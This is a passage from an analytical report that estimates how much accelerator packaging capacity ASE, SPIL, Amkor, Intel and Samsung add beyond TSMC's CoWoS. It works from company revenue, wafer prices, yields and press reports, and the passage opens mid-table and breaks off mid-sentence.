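| FOCoS-Bridge and FOEB | ASE and SPIL | Silicon bridges combined with redistribution layers | CoWoS-L |
| 2.5D with a silicon interposer | Amkor | One silicon interposer, bought from a foundry | CoWoS-S |
| High-density fan-out | Amkor | Redistribution layers | CoWoS-R |

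Sources do not always assign these names to the same companies as the table does. Patel attributed FOEB to ASE, while 聯合新聞網's October 2026 article *先進封裝續強 法人調高日月光投控獲利預估值及目標價* attributes FOCoS-Bridge to SPIL. ASE owns SPIL, so the difference does not affect the group's total, but an analyst who finds separate capacity figures for FOEB and FOCoS-Bridge should check that they describe different lines.

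A process similar to CoWoS may not be qualified for the same products. The best evidence that the bridge version can be used to package an accelerator is AMD's MI200, if Patel is right that ASE packaged it. The MI200 was much smaller than the accelerators of 2026, so it is weak evidence of yields on an interposer of 4,000 mm² or more.

Two newer formats make capacity harder to count. ASE already runs a manual line for square 310 mm panels and planned to have a fully automated one in production by the end of 2026. Wu said he did not count the manual line. SPIL is also leading the development of CoWoP (Chip-on-Wafer-on-PCB) with Nvidia and several circuit board makers, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (2025). CoWoP mounts the module directly on the main circuit board, without a package substrate. These products still need CoW bonding, so a count based on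 bonding would include them, but a count based on oS lines would miss them.

### What ASE's leading-edge revenue pays for

Although LEAP's name suggests advanced packaging capacity, dividing its whole $4 billion by the price of a CoWoS wafer would count almost entirely wafers that don't exist. At the $12,000–17,000 per wafer that Epoch AI estimates, the result would be 235,000–333,000 wafers a year, a quarter or more of TSMC's output.

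In February Wu expected roughly 75% of LEAP revenue to come from packaging and 25% from testing. Tung said the packaging part was still mostly oS work and the testing part mostly wafer sort, in which ASE tests dies on the wafer before packaging. (The Chinese translation on StatementDog mistranslates "OS" as "operating system".) ASE's forecast for 2027 also includes more than $500 million from co-packaged optics, which puts optical connections inside the package.

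The brokers whose forecasts 聯合新聞網 reported in October divide the business in much the same way. They list TSMC's outsourced oS orders, ASE's FOCoS, SPIL's FOCoS-Bridge, AI testing and other AI-related work, for a total of $4.14 billion in 2026 and $8.41 billion in 2027. They also expect oS output to rise from 750,000 to 1.47 million 片, a Chinese counter that usually means wafers in this industry. The article does not define the unit, but the revenue gives a way to check it:

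- ASE's LEAP revenue in 2026 is about $4 billion, and 75% of that is $3 billion.
- Subtracting $0.3 billion of full-process work leaves $2.7 billion, most of it for oS.
- Dividing by 750,000 gives at most $3,600 for each 片.

片 must mean wafers here, or rather the modules cut from them. If it meant single packages, ASE would be charging up to $3,600 to mount one module on a substrate, while TSMC gets $12,000–17,000 for a CoWoS wafer that carries ten or so accelerators, or less than $1,700 for each.

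On that reading, ASE mounts 62,500 wafers' worth of modules a month in 2026, which is most of what TSMC bonds. Adding this to TSMC's capacity would be the double count described in the previous section. Epoch AI's anchors imply 930,000–1,110,000 CoWoS wafers for the year, so the total would be 70–80% too high.

ASE's capital spending is also a poor measure of packaging capacity because much of it goes to testing equipment, buildings and facilities. The company raised its 2026 budget to $11.5 billion in October. In the second quarter, it spent $840 million on packaging equipment and $804 million on testing equipment, according to StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). At that time, about $4 billion of the year's budget was for buildings and facilities, and only 70% of the equipment budget was for leading-edge work.

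The published accounts are less detailed still. ASE Technology Holding (2026) reported NT$151.5 billion of packaging and testing revenue for the third quarter. Mukherjee, in *ASX's LEAP Demand Accelerates*, puts the share from computing chips at 34%, or about $1.6 billion. In 2026, LEAP revenue averages $1 billion a quarter and full-process revenue averages $75 million. Computing revenue is therefore about twenty times full-process revenue, and an analyst who used it as a proxy for added packaging capacity would overestimate by that factor.

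### Converting full-process revenue into wafers

Full-process revenue is the one published figure that isolates work that counts as extra capacity. Dividing it by a price per wafer gives a rough volume:

wafers = full-process revenue ÷ price per CoWoS-equivalent wafer

For all of 2026, $300 million corresponds to about 18,000 wafers at $17,000 each, or 25,000 at $12,000 each, which is about as many as TSMC bonds in a week.

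The same division can be done for the years before and after. Tung said full-process revenue would triple in 2026, which implies about $100 million in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP revenue | $1.6 billion | over $4 billion | about $8 billion |
| Full-process revenue | about $0.1 billion | about $0.3 billion | over $1 billion |
| CoWoS-equivalent wafers in the year | 6,000–8,000 | 18,000–25,000 | at least 59,000–83,000 |
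| Average per month | 500–700 | 1,500–2,100 | at least 4,900–6,900 |

The main weakness of this estimate is the price per wafer. Epoch AI's range describes TSMC's CoWoS, and ASE may charge less. ASE's revenue per wafer would also be lower if the customer supplied the interposer and substrate, because ASE would then book only its own work. At half of Epoch's price, $300 million would represent 35,000–50,000 wafers, or up to about 4,200 a month. The wafer count could also be lower than estimated, because revenue from a full-process order may include final testing.

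Another gap is the volume of CoW work that ASE does for TSMC, which no source gives. TSMC has reportedly outsourced more of this step since August 2026, and ASE may not book it as full-process work if the order covers only bonding. The brokers' October list includes TSMC's oS orders but has no entry for CoW, which suggests that the amount was still small, although some could be counted under "other AI-related revenue".

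### The press figure of 20,000–25,000 wafers a month

The Commercial Times, as relayed by TrendForce on 8 December 2025, gave a much larger number for ASE. The newspaper's sources at equipment makers projected that ASE's "CoWoS capacity" would reach 20,000–25,000 wafers a month by year-end, more than triple its output at the time. The high end of the estimate above is, by coincidence, also 25,000 wafers, but per year.

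The article gives no year for ASE's year-end figure, but the date is almost certainly the end of 2026, the same as for TSMC's target of 120,000–130,000 wafers a month in that article. Otherwise, ASE would have had only three weeks to triple its output. The figure is therefore a forecast made a year ahead by equipment suppliers.

If ASE's capacity grew linearly through 2026, from a third of that level to all of it, its lines could process 160,000–200,000 wafers over the year. At Epoch AI's price, they would earn $1.9–3.4 billion, six to eleven times the $300 million that ASE expects. Several things could explain the gap.

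Part of the capacity may have stood unused. New lines count as capacity once installed but earn nothing until a customer qualifies them. ASE put its average utilisation at 80–85% in the second quarter and said its capacity was close to full apart from lines it was still bringing into service, which included the full-process lines. A monthly average for 2026 is therefore misleading, because most of the revenue would arrive in the fourth quarter. Even if all of it did, ASE would earn $100 million a month in that quarter, equivalent to 5,900–8,300 wafers a month, which is still less than half of the press figure.

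Unused capacity also doesn't explain the starting point. If output was to more than triple to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month, it must have been roughly 6,000–8,000 in December 2025. Even 6,000 a month at $12,000 each comes to $864 million a year. At that rate, ASE would have passed its 2026 full-process target by the spring without installing any new machines. So even before the expansion began, most of what the equipment makers were counting was not what ASE calls full-process packaging.

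Alternatively, the figure could refer to oS work, which reporters often loosely call CoWoS, but only to some of ASE's oS lines, such as those at one site. The total oS volume is too large to match. The brokers' 750,000 wafers for 2026 average 62,500 a month, and scaling that down by LEAP revenue gives about 24,000 a month for 2025, three or four times the output that the December article implies.

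A lower price could account for only part of the gap. For 160,000–200,000 wafers to bring in $300 million, ASE would have to charge $1,500–1,900 for each, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate. Customer-supplied materials might halve the price, but they would not cut it by seven eighths. Such a low price is especially unlikely because ASE's packaging and testing business earned a gross margin of 30.6% in the third quarter, and the company attributed its rising margins partly to its growing share of leading-edge work.

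The type of product does not explain the gap, because a wafer of server processors generates full-process revenue just as a wafer of accelerators does. Product type matters later, when the analyst estimates how many AI chips ASE's wafers represent.

Several explanations probably apply together, since none fits alone. The equipment makers were probably adding up machines that ASE had ordered for several kinds of production line, and some of those machines would not have been ready in 2026. ASE's revenue is better evidence of its output than these orders are. A reasonable central estimate is 18,000–25,000 wafers in 2026, or perhaps double that if customers supply the materials.

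An upper bound should allow for the possibility that the press figure is right, which for 2027 means 25,000 wafers a month × 12 = 300,000 wafers. This is far more than the 59,000–83,000 that ASE's own forecast implies, but ASE said "more than" $1 billion and has repeatedly raised its LEAP forecast. DIGITIMES's figure of 466,000 for ASE and Amkor together is higher still, but it is an estimate of demand, which ASE cannot build enough lines to meet.

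### Whose chips the OSATs package

Morgan Stanley's analysts have reportedly split Nvidia's 2026 demand into about 510,000 wafers at TSMC and 80,000 at OSATs. The OSAT wafers are reportedly mainly for Vera, Nvidia's server processor, and for automotive chips. An estimate of Nvidia's accelerator output should therefore include the 510,000 and exclude most of the 80,000. At the 14 Blackwell devices per wafer that Morgan Stanley has used elsewhere, including all 80,000 would inflate the estimate by up to about 1.1 million accelerators.

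The split is hard to reconcile with ASE's revenue, however. At Epoch AI's price, 80,000 wafers would bring in $1.0–1.4 billion, three to four times what ASE expects from full-process work for all its customers. If Nvidia took every one of ASE's 18,000–25,000 wafers, Amkor would still have to supply at least 55,000. Either Amkor's share is much larger than ASE's, or Nvidia's processors are reaching the OSATs more slowly than Morgan Stanley expected. ASE's lines started late, which makes the second explanation more likely, at least in part.

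The brokers cited by 聯合新聞網 agree with Morgan Stanley about the kind of product ASE packages under its full-service offer. They name Nvidia's Vera, AMD's Venice server processor and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 network chip, none of which is an AI accelerator. DIGITIMES also pointed to Vera and Venice. These analysts may well share sources, but no evidence of comparable quality suggests that ASE packages any current accelerator from start to finish.

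The closest thing to a counterexample is a report about Google's TPU, an accelerator. 三立新聞網's *CoWoS+TPU爆發！「這封測大廠」吃下台積電外溢訂單 目標價上看800元* (2026) cites a broker who credits ASE's growth to TSMC's overflow and TPU orders, but the broker does not say which step ASE performs. Mounting or testing TPUs that TSMC has already bonded would produce the same revenue growth without adding capacity, and this explanation fits what ASE says about the make-up of LEAP.

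Nvidia may be trying to secure more packaging capacity. In November 2026 The Standard carried a Reuters report that Nvidia is providing billions of dollars for factory space and equipment to expand CoWoS packaging at SPIL. The claim rests on one unnamed industry executive. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters, and ASE declined to comment on rumours about its customers. ASE's October call lends the claim some support. According to 聯合新聞網's *日月光上調資本支出 全力搶食測試、CPO大餅*, Tung said on the call that the company would pay for its expansion partly through trade financing arranged with customers, but he did not name any.

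If the report is right, the effect on accelerator output depends on which chips Nvidia sends to SPIL. Extra lines for Vera would free little capacity at TSMC, because Morgan Stanley's split already places Vera mostly at the OSATs. Lines for accelerators, or lines that can switch between the two, would add directly to the total. A customer that pays billions for CoWoS-style equipment would presumably want it to handle HBM, which is a reason to include SPIL's new lines in an upper bound before anyone knows which chips they will package.

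AMD's programme is more public. In late May 2026 AMD named ASE, SPIL and Powertech, a smaller Taiwanese packager, as partners in building 2.5D capacity for its Elevated Fan-out Bridge (EFB). According to the Reuters report, these partnerships are part of more than $10 billion of investments that AMD has announced across Taiwan's semiconductor industry. How much of the money goes to packaging is unclear.

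Analysts link ASE's current work for AMD to the Venice server processor, so a central estimate should treat the new EFB lines as server-processor capacity for now. The lines could still raise AMD's accelerator output indirectly if Venice would otherwise have used some of AMD's wafer allocation at TSMC. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Reuters in October that the company needs more advanced packaging capacity overall and will keep expanding its work with TSMC.

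### Amkor

Amkor describes its business mainly through revenue growth and utilisation. StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of Amkor's call for the second quarter of 2026, reports that average utilisation across all the company's factories rose from the 50s into the 70s, in per cent, and that several technology platforms were running at full capacity. The average is nearly useless for estimating accelerator packaging because it covers phone, car and industrial chips. The full platforms are more relevant, but Amkor did not name them in that remark.

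Amkor had record computing revenue in the third quarter, which Mukherjee attributes to growing use of high-density fan-out. He also mentions growth in its 2.5D programmes and more work with hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. High-density fan-out and 2.5D are the two Amkor processes that resemble CoWoS. However, computing revenue also includes chips for personal computers, and without a separate figure like ASE's for full-process work, it cannot be converted into wafers.

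Amkor's volume can only be inferred from other companies' numbers. Subtracting ASE's wafers from Morgan Stanley's forecast of 80,000 gives 55,000 or more for Amkor in 2026, for Nvidia alone. This result could be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the forecast's accuracy is uncertain and the ASE figure depends on an assumed price. It does show that Amkor's volume might exceed ASE's, and that a bound covering only ASE and SPIL would be incomplete.

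The ten-year agreement that TSMC signed with Amkor in mid-June 2026 fills a gap in TSMC's American plans. TSMC makes processor wafers in Arizona and intends to build two advanced packaging plants there, but in July it was still applying for permission to build the first, which it hopes to open before 2029.

Amkor's site will not be ready much earlier. When the company broke ground in Arizona in October 2025, it planned to complete the first factory in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. On that schedule, the agreement adds no Arizona capacity in 2026 or 2027, even though it was announced during a severe shortage. From 2028 the lines will add to the total, unless TSMC's published figure already includes them.

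## Intel's EMIB and Foveros

ASE's and Amkor's processes resemble CoWoS closely enough that analysts can count their output in wafers. Intel's main packaging process, EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge), has no interposer, so counts of interposer wafers don't include EMIB packages. Intel has used EMIB in its own products since 2017 and expects outside customers to ramp up a newer version, EMIB-T, in 2027.

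### Bridges in the substrate

In CoWoS-L, silicon bridges sit in an interposer, and the interposer sits on the substrate. EMIB puts the bridges in the substrate itself:

1. A chip factory makes a wafer of small bridges with fine wiring and cuts them apart. Intel does this in New Mexico, according to udn's *英特爾檳城先進封裝廠啟動 兩年擬投27億美元裝機* (udn is the web name of 聯合新聞網).
2. A substrate maker builds laminated boards on a large rectangular panel. Wherever two dies will need a dense connection, it sets a bridge into the board and covers it with more wiring.
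3. The packager bonds the processor dies and HBM stacks directly to the substrate. The bumps above the bridges are close together, and the others can be further apart.
4. The packager tests the finished package.

At a press briefing on 4 December 2026, Mark Gardner, who runs Intel's advanced packaging and test business, said that EMIB takes one fewer assembly step than processes that start on a wafer, according to udn's *英特爾祭出先進封裝版摩爾定律 從9倍光罩挑戰40倍*. CoWoS bonds the dies to an interposer and then the module to a substrate, while EMIB bonds the dies once. An analyst who adds up chip-on-wafer (CoW) capacity therefore counts none of Intel's EMIB output.

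Intel's bridge wafers can't be counted as equivalent to CoWoS wafers, because each one can supply many more packages. Intel's largest current design has more than 20 bridges in a package of 120 by 120 mm. If each bridge measured 5 by 10 mm (an example, not a published size), a 300 mm wafer would yield about 1,300 bridges, enough for about 60 packages. The same design at TSMC would need an interposer of about nine reticles, and only about five of those fit on a wafer. In this example, one bridge wafer would supply as many packages as about 12 CoWoS wafers.

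The versions of EMIB differ in what the bridge contains, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*. EMIB-M adds capacitors to the bridge to steady the voltage close to the processor dies. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias, so that power can go straight up through the bridge instead of around it. Intel is preparing EMIB-T for HBM4, the next generation of memory, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews, cited in TrendForce's *Intel Ramps Up Advanced Packaging* (2026). The accelerators that analysts expect Intel to package from 2027 mostly use EMIB-T, so a capacity figure for "EMIB" may include many lines that serve only Intel's own processors.

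### Foveros

Foveros stacks dies on top of one another. Some versions connect them with through-silicon vias and solder bumps. In Foveros Direct, copper pads on the two dies bond to each other without solder.

Intel also combines the two processes in 3.5D packaging. Foveros stacks the processor dies, and EMIB links the stack to its neighbours and to the HBM. Adding Foveros capacity to EMIB capacity would count such a package twice.

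Some Foveros work directly replaces CoWoS. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity reportedly stretched due to AI demand*, Intel confirmed that customers had moved designs meant for CoWoS to Foveros without modifying them. An unmodified design still needs a layer that does the interposer's job, so estimates should count this work alongside CoWoS wafers. Intel did not give a volume.

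### Intel's own chips and outside customers

Intel's first EMIB products, in 2017, were the Kaby Lake-G laptop processor and the Stratix 10 programmable chips. Nearly all its high-end PC and server processors now use EMIB, Foveros or both. The Xeon 6+ server processor (Clearwater Forest) uses Foveros Direct. Gardner told the December briefing that Intel had shipped more than 150 million units across EMIB and Foveros, according to udn's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*. This is good evidence that Intel can run these processes in volume, but much weaker evidence about accelerators, because most of those units were presumably PC processors, which are far smaller and have no HBM.

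Microsoft has made the clearest public commitment by an outside customer. In a joint release with Intel on 18 November, Microsoft (2026) described itself as the first company to announce that it would use EMIB, for chips it designs for its Azure cloud. The companies did not identify the processors, the volumes or the schedule, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* notes. Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft will EMIB von Intel Foundry verwenden* names Microsoft's Maia accelerators as the obvious candidates. The next one, Maia 300, has eight HBM4 stacks and is due to enter service in 2027. TSMC makes its compute dies, though Intel could still package them. But Microsoft also designs server processors, so the agreement may not cover accelerators.

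Gardner named Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as an EMIB customer, along with Microsoft and the network equipment maker Cisco, and said the list was incomplete. Amazon designs both accelerators and server processors, and the evidence again does not show which of them Intel will package.

Google is the largest reported customer, though Intel had still not named it in December. Google reportedly chose EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its ninth-generation TPU, codenamed Humufish (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). Every TPU since the third generation had used CoWoS, according to TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026). *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) gave a volume for 2028. By late August, Liu (2026) described Google's use of EMIB as confirmed in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*.

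Intel said in December that a first EMIB-T customer had taped out its design, meaning the customer had finished it and sent it for manufacture. udn's *英特爾先進封裝設計定案 傳聯發科操刀的Google第九代TPU率先採用* reports press speculation that the chip was the ninth-generation TPU and that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, had worked on it for Google. MediaTek has told investors that it helps customers use both CoWoS and EMIB-T for very large custom chips. This is better evidence than the unnamed sources because it comes from the company itself, but MediaTek did not say that Google was the customer.

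HBM suppliers also have to show that their memory works on an EMIB package. James reported in June that SK hynix was testing this. In December Intel said that HBM from three unnamed suppliers had passed qualification for its nine-reticle packages. They are almost certainly SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate the HBM market. Qualification removes a technical obstacle for Intel's customers, but they still have to buy enough HBM.

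### Sites, timing and capacity

Intel packages chips in volume in New Mexico, where it was expanding EMIB capacity by 30% and Foveros capacity by 150%, according to Tom's Hardware. Converting either percentage into a number of packages requires knowing the starting capacity.

The larger addition is in Penang, Malaysia, where Intel broke ground in 2021 on a plant called PG18. It has 710,000 square feet of clean room, and the first phase of operations has begun. Intel plans to equip and automate PG18 for EMIB and Foveros Direct, spending about $2.7 billion in 2027 and 2028. The building is nearly finished but much of the equipment has yet to arrive, so PG18 will probably add more capacity in 2028 than in 2027.

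Intel also uses EMIB lines at Amkor's K5 plant in Songdo, South Korea. Tien Wu of ASE has said ASE could also buy EMIB-T substrates and assemble packages on them for customers. An analyst who attributes all EMIB output to Intel and then adds Amkor's or ASE's total 2.5D capacity may count these lines twice.

The most specific estimate of EMIB-T capacity comes from unnamed analysts cited in udn's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*. They expect 15,000–20,000 CoWoS-equivalent wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. They also expect TSMC's capacity to grow from 130,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, when Intel's would be 15–17% of TSMC's. The article does not give the package size used in the conversion, which can change the result by a factor of three.

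The report about Google offers a rough check. Suppose the analysts' figures are year-end levels and capacity grows steadily through 2028. Intel could then package 330,000–390,000 wafers' worth of chips that year:

- Low case: (15,000 + 40,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 330,000
- High case: (20,000 + 45,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 390,000

Three million TPUs would use all of that capacity at eight or nine packages per wafer, which corresponds to an interposer smaller than six reticles. At nine reticles and five packages per wafer, they would need 600,000 wafers. So if the TPUs are as large as Intel's new package, either the capacity estimate is too low or the report of three million is too high. Packages for other customers would widen the gap.

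Intel itself has been more cautious about volume. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the second quarter, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said that the EMIB-T backlog was growing and that Intel was working towards high-volume production "to support customer ramps in 2027". In its October results, Intel (2026) listed a project with Lens Technology, a glass processor, among the quarter's foundry achievements, but no EMIB-T customer or output figure.

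The accounts still give some idea of scale. Intel's foundry division, which makes and packages chips, had third-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its divisions from the company total, so outside customers probably paid only about $0.4 billion for foundry work, including wafers. The second-quarter figure was $293 million.

Packaging 15,000–20,000 wafers a month would bring Intel $540 million to $1 billion a quarter at the $12,000–17,000 per wafer that Epoch AI estimates for CoWoS. That is roughly two to three and a half times what Intel earned from all outside foundry customers in the second quarter of 2026. Intel may charge less than TSMC, especially if customers pay for the substrates, but production on that scale should still noticeably raise its external revenue during 2027. If the revenue barely moves, the analysts probably overestimated the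 volume or expected it too soon.

### What the reported yields measure

*Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, August 2026) reported that EMIB-T yields had reached 90%. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) cited a similar figure for package yield from the hardware site Wccftech, which described substrate yield as the main bottleneck. TrendForce also cited a report that Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, was aiming for an initial yield of only about 50% on its EMIB substrates.

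A low substrate yield mostly limits how many packages Intel can start, while a low assembly yield destroys the customer's most expensive parts. Suppose Unimicron starts 1,000 substrates and half of them work. Intel assembles packages on the 500 good ones at a 90% yield and ships 450. Unimicron's failures waste 500 substrates, while Intel's waste 50 substrates and all the processors and HBM attached to them. At the 98% yield that TSMC reports for CoWoS, 500 attempts would waste only ten sets of dies.

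The 90% is also probably a verification yield, because Intel had not begun volume production of EMIB-T in August. Engineers measure verification yield on small batches, often of test packages, to establish that a process works. They can tune the machines for each batch and may use dummy dies in place of working processors and HBM. Production yield covers everything a line makes at full speed for months, on many machines, and each package has to meet the customer's complete specification. Small batches also make the measurement less certain. If 45 of 50 test packages work, the measured yield is 90%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

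A yield measured on one package size may not apply to a larger one. Lee Seok-hee, who leads advanced packaging at Intel's foundry business, told the December briefing that a mainstream package of about 80 by 80 mm would need 10–12 EMIB bridges. The new 120 by 120 mm package has more than 20. If a 12-bridge package has a 90% yield and each bridge is equally likely to fail, a 20-bridge package would have a yield of about 84%.

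Larger substrates suffer in two ways, because fewer fit on each panel and each is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose the panel is 500 mm square and defects occur at random:

| Package | Substrates per panel | Yield | Good substrates per panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 × 80 mm | 36 | 85% | 31 |
| 120 × 120 mm | 16 | 69% | 11 |

The 85% is an assumption based on Lee's statement that Intel's mature EMIB substrates had yields "well above 80%". He said that yields for the nine-reticle substrate were ahead of Intel's year-end target, but gave neither the target nor the yield. An upper estimate can use 90% or more for assembly. A central estimate for 2027 should be lower and treat the supply of good substrates as a separate limit.

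### The work reported in Malaysia

In August 2026 Taiwan's Economic Daily News, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that some back-end packaging work had spilled over from TSMC to Intel's operations in Malaysia, for large customers the two companies share.

Whether this adds any packages depends on what "back-end" means. In chipmaking it usually means every step after wafer fabrication, including bonding the dies and HBM. In discussions of CoWoS it can mean only the later steps, such as oS mounting. If Intel only mounts modules that TSMC has already bonded, its work, like ASE's oS work, adds nothing to the total unless mounting is the bottleneck.

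If TSMC instead ships bare processor dies to Malaysia and Intel bonds them to HBM, those packages are additional to the ones made on TSMC's packaging lines. Data on Korean memory exports to Malaysia, relayed by TrendForce, favour this reading, since a module that needs only mounting already has its HBM. But Intel does not expect to make EMIB-T in volume until 2027, and a chip designed for CoWoS-L cannot simply switch to an EMIB substrate. Any additional packages in August would therefore have to come from older EMIB, Foveros or test production.

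A central estimate for 2026 should exclude the Malaysian work. A strict upper bound needs an allowance for it, but the reports give no volume to base one on.

### Whether Intel is a second source from 2027

Customers have good reasons to make EMIB-T succeed. According to James, TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027. Tan has said that substrates are so scarce that several customers have prepaid for theirs, which is a stronger commitment than an evaluation. Intel also built more than 20 test vehicles for outside customers in 2026.

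Intel may win further orders because of package size. Lee said Intel was the only company already producing a nine-reticle package. udn's *英特爾9倍光罩封裝啟動首批生產 三家記憶體廠HBM通過驗證* reports that TSMC has five-reticle packages in volume production and is still developing its nine-reticle version. A designer that needs a nine-reticle package in early 2027 may have no supplier other than Intel.

In January 2026, TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* (2026) described most customers as cautious about EMIB because of unresolved technical problems. That judgement is now dated, since Intel has obtained its first tape-out, HBM qualification and a public commitment from Microsoft. TrendForce's August view that EMIB-T's performance and reliability at scale still needed full validation has held up better, because first production lots do not provide that validation.

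Substrate supply is a more serious doubt, because EMIB moves some of the difficulty from the packaging plant to the substrate maker. Unimicron and two Japanese companies are aiming for mass production in 2027, the same year Intel's customers want to ramp up. If the substrate makers are six months late, Intel's assembly lines will be partly idle even with new equipment in Penang. In July, Intel named substrates among the industry's severe shortages.

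Intel's own processors may also compete with its customers' chips for packaging capacity. Tan said in October that Intel's immediate priority was finding more supply for its Xeon server processors, which also use EMIB and Foveros. *Intel-Aktie verliert ein Drittel an Wert* (2026), a report on the results, attributes part of Intel's trouble meeting demand to material shortages. Intel has not said how it would divide scarce substrates or assembly lines between Xeons and customers' accelerators.

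These doubts are more about how much Intel will contribute, and when, than about whether it will contribute at all. If EMIB-T capacity grows steadily from almost nothing to 15,000–20,000 wafers a month over 2027, Intel can package 90,000–120,000 wafers' worth of chips that year. That range is a reasonable starting point for a central estimate, which should be lower if substrates are late. A ceiling should assume the analysts' high figure of 20,000 wafers a month all year, or 240,000 in total.

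## Samsung's I-Cube and the smaller suppliers

An accelerator such as Microsoft's Maia 300 uses processor dies from TSMC, so it appears in a count of TSMC's logic wafers even if Intel packages it. Samsung, however, can make both the processor and the HBM and package them itself. A chip built entirely at Samsung does not appear in TSMC's figures for logic wafers, CoWoS wafers or revenue, so comparing those figures will not reveal it. Epoch AI allows for such chips in its logic estimate but not in its packaging estimate.

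Packaging volumes appear to be small so far. Based on the best available shipment figure, which is for the Chinese company Baidu, Samsung's known accelerator packaging in 2025 was at most about 1% of TSMC's. Smaller suppliers such as Powertech are unlikely to add much volume before 2028.

### I-Cube and X-Cube

I-Cube (short for Interposer-Cube) is Samsung's family of side-by-side packaging processes, and X-Cube is its name for die stacking. Samsung's product page now shortens the names to Cube-S, Cube-E and so on, and classes some versions as "2.3D". An analyst searching for 2.5D capacity could therefore overlook them.

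| Process | What connects the dies | Closest equivalent | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-Cube S | One silicon interposer | CoWoS-S | Qualified for production up to 3.3 reticles and eight HBM stacks |
| I-Cube R | Redistribution layers | CoWoS-R | Wiring 2 micrometres wide in development |
| I-Cube E | Silicon bridges inside redistribution layers | CoWoS-L | Version with 12 HBM stacks planned for 2025 |
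| X-Cube with bumps (Cube-T) | Through-silicon vias and tiny solder bumps | Foveros | Ready for mass production |
| X-Cube with hybrid bonding (Cube-H) | Copper pads bonded without solder | Foveros Direct | In development |

I-Cube S is the version that matters most for accelerators. According to 3D InCites' *Samsung Foundry Forum*, its eight-stack version has room for two logic dies, the same arrangement as Nvidia's Blackwell. I-Connect007's *Samsung Electronics* notes that larger silicon interposers are more likely to warp. I-Cube E avoids a single large piece of silicon, but Samsung builds it with a panel-level process, so analysts would need to convert its output to wafer equivalents before comparing it with CoWoS.

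As with Foveros and EMIB, one accelerator could use both X-Cube and I-Cube, so adding their capacities could count the same accelerator twice. Samsung also cites HBM and camera sensors as proof that its 3D packaging works, and a figure for its "3D packaging capacity" could mostly cover those products.

Samsung's packaging lines are harder to trace because the company owns every step. ASE and Amkor buy their silicon interposers from foundries, but Samsung makes its own, so data on interposer sales would miss Samsung's. Customers can also choose an outside packager such as Amkor, so some Samsung-made processors are packaged elsewhere. Samsung (2021) announced H-Cube, which holds six HBM stacks, as joint work with Amkor and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a sister company, so H-Cube packages could be attributed to either Samsung or Amkor.

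When it launched a dedicated packaging business, Samsung (2023) also offered to combine its own memory and processors with silicon from other suppliers. The maker of a processor is therefore an unreliable guide to where it was packaged.

Samsung's product page gives no monthly capacity for any of these processes. Its output has to be estimated from the customers that use them.

### Baidu's Kunlun chips

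Baidu was the first notable customer. In December 2019, Samsung and Baidu said that the first Kunlun accelerator would enter mass production in early 2020, using Samsung's 14-nanometre process and I-Cube (Samsung, 2019). In *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor with Samsung I-Cube 2.5D Package Technology Advanced Packaging*, TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, identified the package as I-Cube S with two HBM stacks.

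In January 2022 Patel wrote that Baidu was Samsung's only major customer for I-Cube. But Baidu's second-generation chip did not use I-Cube; it was a single die made by TSMC and mounted without an interposer, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis*.

Baidu used I-Cube again in its third-generation chip, the P800. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) puts its computing power at about the level of Nvidia's A100, from the generation before Hopper. The chip comes in two packages that fit the same socket. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) found that one is Samsung's I-Cube S with four HBM stacks and the other uses a silicon interposer made in China.

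Shipments put a limit on the Samsung version. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary, shipped about 116,000 cards in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. If each card carries one package, and every package used an interposer of 3.3 reticles, the largest size that Samsung lists as fully qualified, a wafer would yield about 16:

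- 116,000 ÷ 16 = 7,250 wafers in the year, or about 600 a month
- 7,250 ÷ 600,000–690,000 CoWoS wafers at TSMC = 1.1–1.2%

The true share was probably lower. Some of the cards must have used the Chinese interposer, others may have been older models, and a package with four HBM stacks should need less than 3.3 reticles.

Samsung may also have stopped this work before most of those cards shipped. Akihabara News' *Samsung Halts Supply of AI Chips to Baidu* dates the end of Kunlun packaging to 22 January 2025 and attributes it to US export controls. The outlet is minor, but other reports fit its account. That April, SamMobile (2025) relayed a claim that Samsung had sold Kunlunxin more than three years' supply of logic dies. A buyer expecting to lose its packager would have good reason to stockpile dies and have them packaged domestically. The two P800 packages are consistent with that sequence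 but don't prove it.

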